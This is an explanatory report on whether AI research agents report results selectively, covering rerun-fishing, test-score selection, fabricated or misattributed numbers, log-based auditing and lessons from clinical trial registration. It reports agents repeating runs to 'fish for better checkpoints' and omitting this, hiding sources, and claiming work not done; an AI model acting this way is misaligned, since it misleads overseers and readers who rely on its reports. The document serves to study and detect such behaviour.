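If analysts log everything they try, the log can serve as a yardstick for the result they report. Miao and colleagues call their version the agentic bootstrap. Agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the same data and log each attempt, a separate AI reviewer removes the attempts with major errors, and the remaining results form a distribution. For a reported result t, they then calculate an "m-value":

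m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

A significance test produces a p-value, which measures how unusual a result would be if only chance in the data were at work and the analysis stayed fixed. The m-value measures how unusual the result is compared with the results of all the analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data. An m-value below 0.05 means the result is among the most extreme 5%.

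For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 survived review. About 71% of these found a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than chance in the data did. Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by human teams with this distribution. Of the human analyses with a statistically significant result, 40% fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. The researchers read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

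That reading depends on whether the agents try the same range of methods as people. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent tried. Gao and Xiao found a similar gap. All 150 of their agents fitted the same kind of trend line, and none used a method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, perhaps partly because of how the instructions were worded. If agents explore too narrow a range, the logged results will vary less than they should, and an honest but unusual analysis will look extreme even though it may be the right one.

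Gao and Xiao try to reduce the first problem by having one agent list the possible choices and another strike out the invalid ones before anyone sees a result. They applied this method to ten published studies at a median cost of $56 per study. In two of the studies, none of the valid analyses kept both the direction and the significance of the published finding. The highest share that did was 78%, for one outcome in another study.

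A developer's log is a weaker basis for judging a result than a set of independent analyses. The log shows whether the reported result was unusually favourable among those the agent tried, but the agent's aims may already have shaped what it tried, as they did in the later rounds of Miao and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer with access to the data can run a set of independent analyses, which cost about $100 for the immigration question. These would show how unusual the reported result is, but not how many analyses the developer ran before reporting it.

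## Do AI research agents report selectively?

A reviewer judging a best score needs to know how the agent chose the run it reported and whether it mentioned the others. The evidence on both points is mixed. Some agents chose runs using scores they should not have used, or repeated training until a run scored well by chance and said little or nothing about the repeats. Others dropped their most attractive claims and reported failures. Selective reporting seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model, although no experiment has separated their effects.

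### Choosing by test score

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and hold out the test data to evaluate the best version.

Luo and colleagues examined whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, let test scores influence which experiment they select. They invented a task that neither system could have encountered before, in which a model must learn the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They took five experiments from the logs of each of 20 projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and showed them to the part of the system that picks the winner.

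Next they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score and the one with the worst had the best. Everything else stayed the same. They repeated each choice ten times, for a total of 200 choices per system with the true scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, true scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, true scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
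|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems chose differently when the test scores were reversed, which suggests that neither ignored the scores. Agent Laboratory's preference for the best-trained candidate fell by almost half. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst-trained candidate in 49% of the reversed trials, but never when the scores were true. The two systems use different selection procedures, which may explain why one system's choices changed more than the other's. Agent Laboratory rates each experiment separately from 0 to 1, while the AI Scientist v2 considers all five together.

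This is a flaw in the design of the systems more than a sign of dishonesty. The component that picks the winner had access to the test scores, and a developer could hide them. The reversal is also an extreme case. A method that does well in validation but badly in the test looks overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its data instead of the underlying rule, and a careful human might distrust it too. In ordinary projects the scores mostly agree, so choosing by test score would change the winner less often. The experiment measured only which candidate the system picked, and a paper about that candidate could still have mentioned the other four.

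Both systems are old by late-2026 standards. Luo and colleagues ran them in 2025, using OpenAI's o3-mini to write the code for the AI Scientist v2. But a stronger model would not remove the flaw by itself. Anthropic's April study, which allowed unlimited submissions, had a similar weakness even though its agents were much newer.

The same two systems chose accuracy measures arbitrarily, but they showed no sign of picking the more flattering of two. Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid measures, one weighted towards strings with many different shapes and the other towards strings with many colours. They then mislabelled some of the test data so that one measure would come out lower. A system selecting for high scores would have reported only the colour measure whenever the shape measure was lower, but neither system did this in any run. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure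 in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether it was higher or lower. The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both and used a measure of its own.

Selection can also begin before the first run. Luo and colleagues offered the AI Scientist v2 20 datasets of graded difficulty. It chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when shown the best known score on each dataset, and 18% of the time without those scores. In another experiment, the system cut down or replaced the supplied dataset in 5 of 20 runs, and some of the resulting papers did not mention it. Three of those five runs reported 100% accuracy, although the researchers had mislabelled enough of the original data to cap accuracy at 70% or 80%. To understand those results, a reader would need to know which data each run used as well as its score, which is one reason to record the full configuration.

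### Reruns in search of a lucky score

A more recent test used stronger models and a harder problem. InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, measures whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It is used in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

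Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were each told to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. Neither came close to matching SDPO. When they stopped making progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). The transcripts show that both agents recognised that this would falsely raise their scores and did it anyway.

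Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out entirely, so readers had little chance to notice them. Owen and Bye do not decide whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently, but they excluded the gains from the reruns.

After that correction, Fable 5's claimed improvement disappeared entirely. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment and 15% on a stricter one. The stricter assessment also accounts for Sol's method making training much slower, so the difference between the two figures is not a measure of selective reporting.

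The agents were also selective in describing their methods and sources. Both described their techniques at length, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that their reasoning showed they had used. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but never mentioned the technique in its account, even though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. A reader who saw the abandoned attempt would have a better idea of where the final method came from.

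METR (2026), which tested Sol before its release, found that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. R&D World reports that the rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had seen in any public model, and that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes fabricated research results. These problems are broader than selective reporting, but they make it less surprising that Sol did not report its reruns.

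Repeated runs can be legitimate, since they are the standard way to measure noise. The AI company Prime Intellect set agents a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and gave them an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agents measured the noise themselves, and those attempts were concentrated at the top of the results table. In 42 of these, they also found that results vary even with the same recipe and random seed, because graphics processors do not behave identically each time. Several models used this finding to compare recipes more fairly. A run list from such an agent could look much like Fable 5's, with the same configuration repeated many times. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would check whether the agent used the repeats to estimate the noise or reported the highest score among them.

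### Agents that gave up attractive claims

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference referees would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the human study without seeing its findings.

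The graders rejected both papers, but not for concealment. Kirgis and colleagues searched the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved for experiments or data that the agents had hidden or misrepresented to make a conclusion more compelling. They found none. To their surprise, the agents tended instead to start with marketable claims and drop them in favour of negative results. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs.

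One agent studied whether training can give a language model a personality trait that carries over to new behaviour. It had planned to report that traits do carry over, but dropped that claim when an early test found no effect. Later it ran a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its new main claim. Given a one-day extension, it spent nine hours on one more method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

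The other agent was looking for a way to detect when new tables of data differ from those a model can handle. It abandoned each of its first hypotheses after failed experiments and decided to write a paper reporting a negative result. Repeating the experiment on a second model then seemed to reverse the finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. An agent optimizing only for a positive result would have had a reason to skip that check.

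David Africa, who graded the first paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the results. He also objected that the five main personality traits appeared hand-picked. His criticism is compatible with the log review, because an agent can describe every experiment it ran and still have picked its traits or training data because they suited the conclusion.

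Honest negative results can also mislead. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The agent's own reviewing tool had flagged the same problem, since the agent had tested only six hand-designed statistics. Some project researchers thought that settling on a negative answer so early resembled gaming the task. A run list helps here too, because it shows readers that the negative conclusion rests on only six failed attempts.

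The log review is careful, but it covers very few projects. The main experiment had two runs, and there were also two pilots and a check on another model. If an agent hid something in one project out of four, a review of two projects would still find nothing hidden 56% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative and acknowledge that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will make explosive progress. That doubt might incline them to find fault with the agents, so it would not lead them to their favourable verdict on honesty.

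### Missing work and false claims

A much larger test makes agents look less reliable, though it measures more than selective reporting. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and set conditions that a good study would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. Their instructions listed the conditions, including a requirement that the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 submissions four times.

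Of those submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. Many submissions had several faults. These three faults are mostly errors or fabrications, so reviewers need to check where the results came from more than they need a list of abandoned runs. *Beyond fabrication* examines misattributed numbers in papers by research agents. Two less common faults are closer to selective reporting: 23 submissions used held-out data during development, and 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions.

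Lee and colleagues found that 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records that the task required, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed, or a record of the work attempted. For most submissions, therefore, a reviewer could not establish whether the reporting was selective.

Planned runs can go missing without any apparent attempt to hide them, as happened in one of Fable 5's projects. The agent planned to test four variants of a method at each of two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included the variants at only one setting. The agent then built a completeness check from the launch program's list, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, even though four planned runs had never started. The run list would have looked complete to anyone who didn't compare it with the original plan.

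The newest models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, failed every time. They still did when Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the conditions, so strict marking is not the main reason they failed. Astra's lead deserves some caution because Astra was also the judge.

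### Why the findings differ

The researchers disagree partly because they were looking for different things. Luo and colleagues observed which experiment a system preferred, Owen and Bye compared write-ups with transcripts, Kirgis and colleagues searched for concealment, and Lee and colleagues checked papers against a long list of conditions. The same agent could pass one of these tests and fail another if, for example, it picked its winner by test score but openly described all five candidates.

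The tasks also rewarded different behaviour. In InnovationEval, the agents had to beat a baseline on a numerical measure, and a lucky rerun brought them closer. Agents in the shadow evaluations would have gained little from another training run with a different seed, because they had to answer a question and a well-supported "no" was acceptable.

Claude Opus 4.8 allows a rough comparison because it worked both with and without a leaderboard. In Anthropic's August study, it competed for a place on a leaderboard and sometimes re-ran the same model in the hope of a better score. In the shadow evaluations, it had no leaderboard, and the log review found no re-runs of this kind. The comparison is suggestive at best. Such re-runs appeared in only 1.6% of the August study's transcripts, so a review of two projects there might well have found none either, although a six-day project offers far more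 opportunities for them than one cycle of that study.

Criticism during the work may also have made the agents more cautious in their claims. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which didn't fix the research but left fewer inflated claims in the papers. A user's instructions can have the opposite effect, as Bertran and colleagues found when they told agents to look for the strongest possible support for a hypothesis.

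The choice of model explains only some of the variation. Sol passed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on 6 of 15 submissions but left its reruns out of its InnovationEval paper. In one of the projects Lee and colleagues describe, it also openly reported that its method had missed its targets. Astra had the best integrity record of the nine agents but did not name the technique it had partly rebuilt. A developer therefore cannot use a model's good record on other tasks to show that a particular result is free of selection. The risk is highest when an agent optimises a noisy score with no limit on attempts, as in much of the automated research on AI safety.

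### Selection between whole projects

People also report selectively, often at a level that no agent's log covers. Suppose each paper a system writes has a 20% chance of passing peer review. A developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can then announce that the system writes publishable papers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this as an objection to using peer review to test research agents, since a developer can report the acceptances without disclosing the failed attempts. In a July report on how much AI speeds up AI research, METR (2026) similarly says that published cases of agents solving optimisation problems favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

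The AI Scientist's workshop paper was reported more openly. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that they submitted the system's three manuscripts only to the workshop and had agreed beforehand to withdraw any that were accepted. But people had already filtered the system's output at every stage, keeping the most promising ideas, experiments and papers. The final three manuscripts had to fit the workshop's topic, have code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and be properly formatted.

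None of those final criteria required a good result, and the successful paper reported a negative one, which suited a workshop on ideas that had not worked. Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper, but it does not establish how often the system does so. That rate depends on how many ideas and manuscripts the team discarded.

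One team that attempted autonomous research four times published an account of its three failures as well as its success. It started with more than 135 published papers and narrowed them down to four project ideas, which it gave to its agents. Three projects failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was one of 48 accepted, from 254 valid submissions, at a 2025 conference for AI-written research. The successful project was also the simplest. It analysed a model's answers and required no training, whereas the others involved complex models or several agents that had to coordinate. Someone who read only the conference paper would overestimate both how often the agents succeed and how difficult a project they can manage. Even a complete experiment record for that paper would not correct this impression, because the three failures were separate projects with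 their own records.

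## Do reviewers find more faults when they can read the logs?

Within a single project, an AI auditor catches many more faults when it has the logs and code as well as the paper, but it also flags many sound papers as faulty. Luo and colleagues measured both effects on papers by Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, the two systems whose choice of experiment depended on test scores.

### One auditor, with and without the logs

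The auditor, a May 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for four faults: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and post-hoc selection, which means running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. In one condition, the auditor read the task description, the finished paper and a list of warning signs. In the other, it also had the trace logs and the code. In both, it answered yes or no to whether the fault was present and gave its evidence.

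| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time. (*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, a 2026 paper on AI research and peer review, gives the figures as 53.7% and 81.5%, probably from a later version of the experiment.) The auditor improved most at detecting leaked test data, since anyone who reads the code can see which data a model trained on. For post-hoc selection, it caught twice as many cases with the logs but still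 missed a third, and its false alarms hardly changed.

Luo and colleagues report a p-value below one in ten million for each of the four faults, but their published accuracies support a value that low only for leaked test data. For post-hoc selection, the auditor gave 140 correct answers out of 200 with the logs and 107 without them. The p-value for that difference is about 0.001, which is still good evidence that the extra material helped.

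They recommend that journals and conferences require complete trace logs and code with every manuscript from an automated research system, and actively audit what they receive. They also want developers to release this material themselves.

### Most flagged papers would be innocent

In the experiment, half of the projects had the fault. Suppose instead that a conference receives 1,000 agent-written papers and that 100 of them involve post-hoc selection. With the logs, the auditor would flag 67 of those 100, along with 243 (27%) of the 900 sound papers. Only 22% of the 310 flagged papers would have the fault.

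In general, if b is the share of papers with the fault, d the share of faulty papers that the auditor catches and f the share of sound papers that it flags,

share of flagged papers with the fault = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With the paper alone, the auditor would flag 257 papers and be right about 32 of them (12%), which is barely better than picking papers at random. The logs therefore make a flag more informative, but not enough to justify rejecting a paper. A conference could use the flags to decide which papers to examine more closely, though 33 of the 690 papers that the auditor passed would still have the fault.

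Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If the auditor caught every case of post-hoc selection but still flagged 27% of sound papers, only 29% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 67% of cases but flagged only 7% of sound papers, about half would be right. Both results assume that 10% of papers have the fault, but nobody knows the true share. If half of all papers had it, 71% of the flags would be right at the auditor's current rates of 67% detection and 27% false alarms.

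### Which part of the record helped?

Some of the improvement comes from the way Luo and colleagues built the test. The two systems seldom or never leaked test data or chose flattering measures on their own, so the researchers planted these faults by hand. To plant a leak, for example, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data and edited the logs to match. They describe no matching change to the paper, so an auditor with only the paper had little chance of noticing the leak. They also told the auditor which fault to look for, which referees are not told.

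The published instructions for detecting post-hoc selection end with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the auditor received that wording, its score on post-hoc selection may understate its ability.

The main limitation for the question of abandoned runs is that the study didn't test their effect separately. When the auditor looked for post-hoc selection, it had the code and logs of every configuration the system had tried. No other condition gave it only the reported run's record, or a list of runs without the logs. The rise from 32% to 67% could therefore come from the abandoned runs, the reported run's own logs, or both.

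The list of warning signs suggests that auditors might have needed much less material. One sign is a test score well above the same run's training and validation scores, which an auditor can check without seeing any other run. Another is that the system ran several experiments and reported only the one with the best test score, which a list of runs with their scores would show.

### Newer auditors

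More recent tests use stronger models, but none separately measures the value of abandoned runs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents wrote 117 computer-science papers for about $9 each. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as its average for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Three AI reviewers with access to the code, logs and results gave each agent's papers an average score 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than the manuscript-only reviewer did.

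Zhang and colleagues also inspected every paper themselves and found that the text or results did not match the files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. A reviewer who reads only a polished manuscript can miss such mismatches. For Codex and Kimi Code, the manuscript-only reviewer preferred papers on topics that needed a graphics processor, whereas the reviewers with the files preferred papers on topics that did not. Experiments on graphics processors fail more often, and the files show the failures. But the manuscript-only reviewer was a different system from the other three, so scores may have dropped partly because those three were stricter.

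Auditors that have the full record can still overlook unreported work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the ordinary paper with a structured research package designed for agents to read. To test an auditor based on Claude Code, the researchers planted errors in packages that had already passed a structural check. The auditor caught every fabricated or overstated claim, but only 22% of "orphan experiments", which aren't connected to any claim. An abandoned run that the write-up never mentions would look much the same. The paper suggests using a fixed structural check to catch orphan experiments. A short program could do this by comparing the list of experiments with the list of claims.

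False alarms also still occur. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, GPT-5 inspected 46 runs for cheating. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand and confirmed the cheating it had flagged, but found that it had also marked many harmless runs for review. Reviewers of papers from *FARS* (2026), a fully automated research system, compared every claim with the code, logs and raw outputs. The most common problem, found in 22.7% of 282 reviews, was a flawed experimental design. Reviewers almost always recorded severe faults they could confirm in the code as formal violations, but usually listed softer ones only as weaknesses.

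There is less evidence on human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Several credited the AI reviewers with finding faults in the code that the human reviewers had missed, and one wrote that checking the code was the only thing the AI did better. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent*, machine-learning researchers looked for errors in an agent's paper. One group had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools, while the other also had an AI audit agent. This measures the value of an AI assistant, but cannot show what the researchers would gain from reading the logs themselves.

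### Numbers from the wrong run

An auditor can also use the record to check where a reported number came from. *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which Lee and colleagues asked nine agents to write follow-up studies, provides the best data on this because the researchers released each agent's working files along with the judge's verdicts and reasons. To pass the integrity check, a submission had to meet all of its roughly 18 criteria, and only 21 of the 135 submissions did.

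Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the opinions of the scientists who had set the tasks. The grading matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met its goal, and 83% of their criticisms of major weaknesses that the criteria covered. The researchers did not ask the scientists about integrity, so the comparison provides little evidence about the 114 failures.

*Beyond fabrication*, an October 2026 re-analysis by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, examines those failures more closely. The judge found that papers failed 52% of the criteria on matching the code and 38% of those on traceable numbers. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. The judge found failures on only 5% of the criteria for selective reporting, though gaps in the submitted records may have hidden some cases.

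Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 were results that they could trace to the right source, and 53 were results without proper support. For 47 of the 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they put this share at 81%.

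In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the figure came from the baseline run. In others, agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or one seed's result as the mean of three. These mistakes can exaggerate a method's performance as much as selective reporting does. To recognise that the 0.9992 came from the baseline, a reviewer needs the baseline's results as well as the new method's.

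The four-in-five figure may overstate how many of these numbers were real results in the wrong place. An agent's files contain so many values that an invented number will often match one by accident. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested deliberately wrong numbers, 88% still matched something in the files. In one of their examples, a paper gives 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, and the only match is a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. They describe such unrelated matches as few but don't count them.

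For the same reason, finding a reported number somewhere in the files is weak evidence that it is supported. A program that accepted every number that appeared in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

### Tying a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the context of a number as well as its value. It uses no AI model and works in four steps:

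1. It extracts each decimal number or percentage from the paper, together with the words around it. In a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It searches the result files for every entry that rounds to the same value, ignoring code, notes and large blocks of raw data.
3. It scores each match by how many words the entry's label and file path share with the number's context in the paper.
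4. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same context. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The score in the third step is

score = shared words / √(words in the paper's context × distinct words in both contexts combined)

If the paper's context has nine words, the entry's label has four, and they share three, then together they contain ten distinct words and the score is 3 / √90, or 0.32. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

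One paper reports a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. This entry scored 0.38, higher than all the decoys, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

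Human labelers confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, or 92%. On submissions held out for a final test, it was 27 of 29. But the checker certified only 23% of the results in those submissions. Of the 31 uncertified numbers sampled, 19 were also traceable, so a reviewer who treated every uncertified number as false would usually be wrong.

Given the same paper excerpts and the three best matches for each number, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. When both accepted a number in the final comparison, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. A reviewer could therefore accept the numbers the checker certifies and use a language model to sort the rest for human inspection.

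The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are. In their labelled sample, the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers, both for Sol and for the other agents. But if its certificates are equally reliable for Astra, it must have recognised at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers. Clearer labels in the result files probably explain part of the difference. The researchers suggest having agents insert numbers into their papers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them, which they expect would prevent most of the misattribution.

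Even a perfect checker would certify the best score of 40 attempts as readily as the score of a single attempt.

### How much depends on the judge

The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was fairly consistent. It checked the integrity of each submission four times, and its pass-or-fail verdicts differed for only 11 of the 135 submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Opus passed 12 of the 30, while Astra had passed 6. Opus passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed.

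Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. Compared with Astra, Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. This might mean it favours its own developer's models, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. The judges also ran in different software and had different access to the files, so their disagreement may not be due only to the models behind them.

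An AI judge may also check too few numbers. Astra applied only two or three traceability criteria to each submission and rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers about as highly as Sol's. But the checker, which looks at every number it can extract, certified 14% of the numbers in Opus's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reports its main results correctly and is less careful with the rest, though they would need a larger labelled sample to confirm this.

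The success rates in *ReproBridge* (2026) also depended on the auditor. The paper tested whether agents reproduce published results more often when the released code is better organised. Codex and Claude audited the attempts that had produced the right numbers and rejected those that had not obtained them properly. They disagreed about how many to reject, but both found that better-organised code helped. Two people also traced 818 outcomes back to the original execution records and agreed on a verdict for each. Nobody has done the same for the integrity criteria on which Astra and Opus disagreed, so it is unclear which of them was too strict or too lenient.

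## What did trial registration and the AllTrials campaign achieve in medicine?

Unreported trials have been a problem in medicine for decades. A drug company that runs six trials and publishes only the best two can mislead every doctor who reads them. Public registration has made it harder to hide a trial, but it has done less to stop researchers from changing what they report about one, mainly because few people compare the papers with the registry.

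### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Before starting any trial meant to support an application, a company has to tell the FDA and submit a protocol, the detailed plan for running the trial and analysing its data. Afterwards the company reports the results the protocol called for and hands over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The FDA therefore held a nearly complete experiment record while most doctors could see only what journals published.

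Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals to measure how the published record differed from the FDA's (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
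|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful, but the FDA counted 38 successes among all 74 trials (51%).

In each of the 11 trials in the fourth column, the drug failed to beat a placebo on the primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to decide whether a treatment works. Nine of the papers left that result out. The other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result on another measure.

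The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues expressed each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients vary. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, the average was 0.37. Roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap therefore came from omitting the unpublished trials, and 0.04 from the way the published ones were written up.

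In AI research, an abandoned run resembles an unpublished trial, and a discarded analysis resembles a switched outcome. Readers could have identified the missing trials from a list of all 74, but they would have needed the protocols to notice the 11 that changed their main result.

The drugs still beat placebo on average in the FDA's data, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

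### What a registry entry fixes

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before its results exist. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists 20 items that every entry should contain. According to the AllTrials campaign plan, these items cover the reason for the trial, the participants, the treatment, the primary and main secondary outcomes, and the planned methods of collecting and analysing data. Each entry gets a date and a number. Researchers may amend an entry, but on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, anyone can see the earlier versions.

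A registry entry shows that a trial exists and which result its researchers promised to treat as the main one. It contains no patient data, and it includes the trial's results only if someone adds them later.

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 a committee of editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered from the start. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% within five months. It required little effort from the editors because researchers wanted to publish.

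The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal duty in the US for many trials of drugs and medical devices. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, those responsible must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when they finish collecting data on the primary outcome. A more detailed rule has been in force since 18 January 2017.

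The law's requirements do not apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies that were on ClinicalTrials.gov in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Exempt studies include Phase 1 drug trials (small early tests that mostly look at safety and dosage), feasibility studies of devices, and studies that only observe patients.

### Signs that registration worked

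Antidepressants offer a rare before-and-after comparison. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier study on 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) appeared with their disappointing results intact, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper classifies the older trials slightly differently from the original.) The journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and it vanished when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

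The 2022 paper lists 30 trials, and the six that never reached a journal all lack a registry number. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in some form. This is a more direct clue, but some of the pattern may be due to age, because trials that ended before registration became routine also ended when companies hid failures more freely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have improved reporting without new rules.

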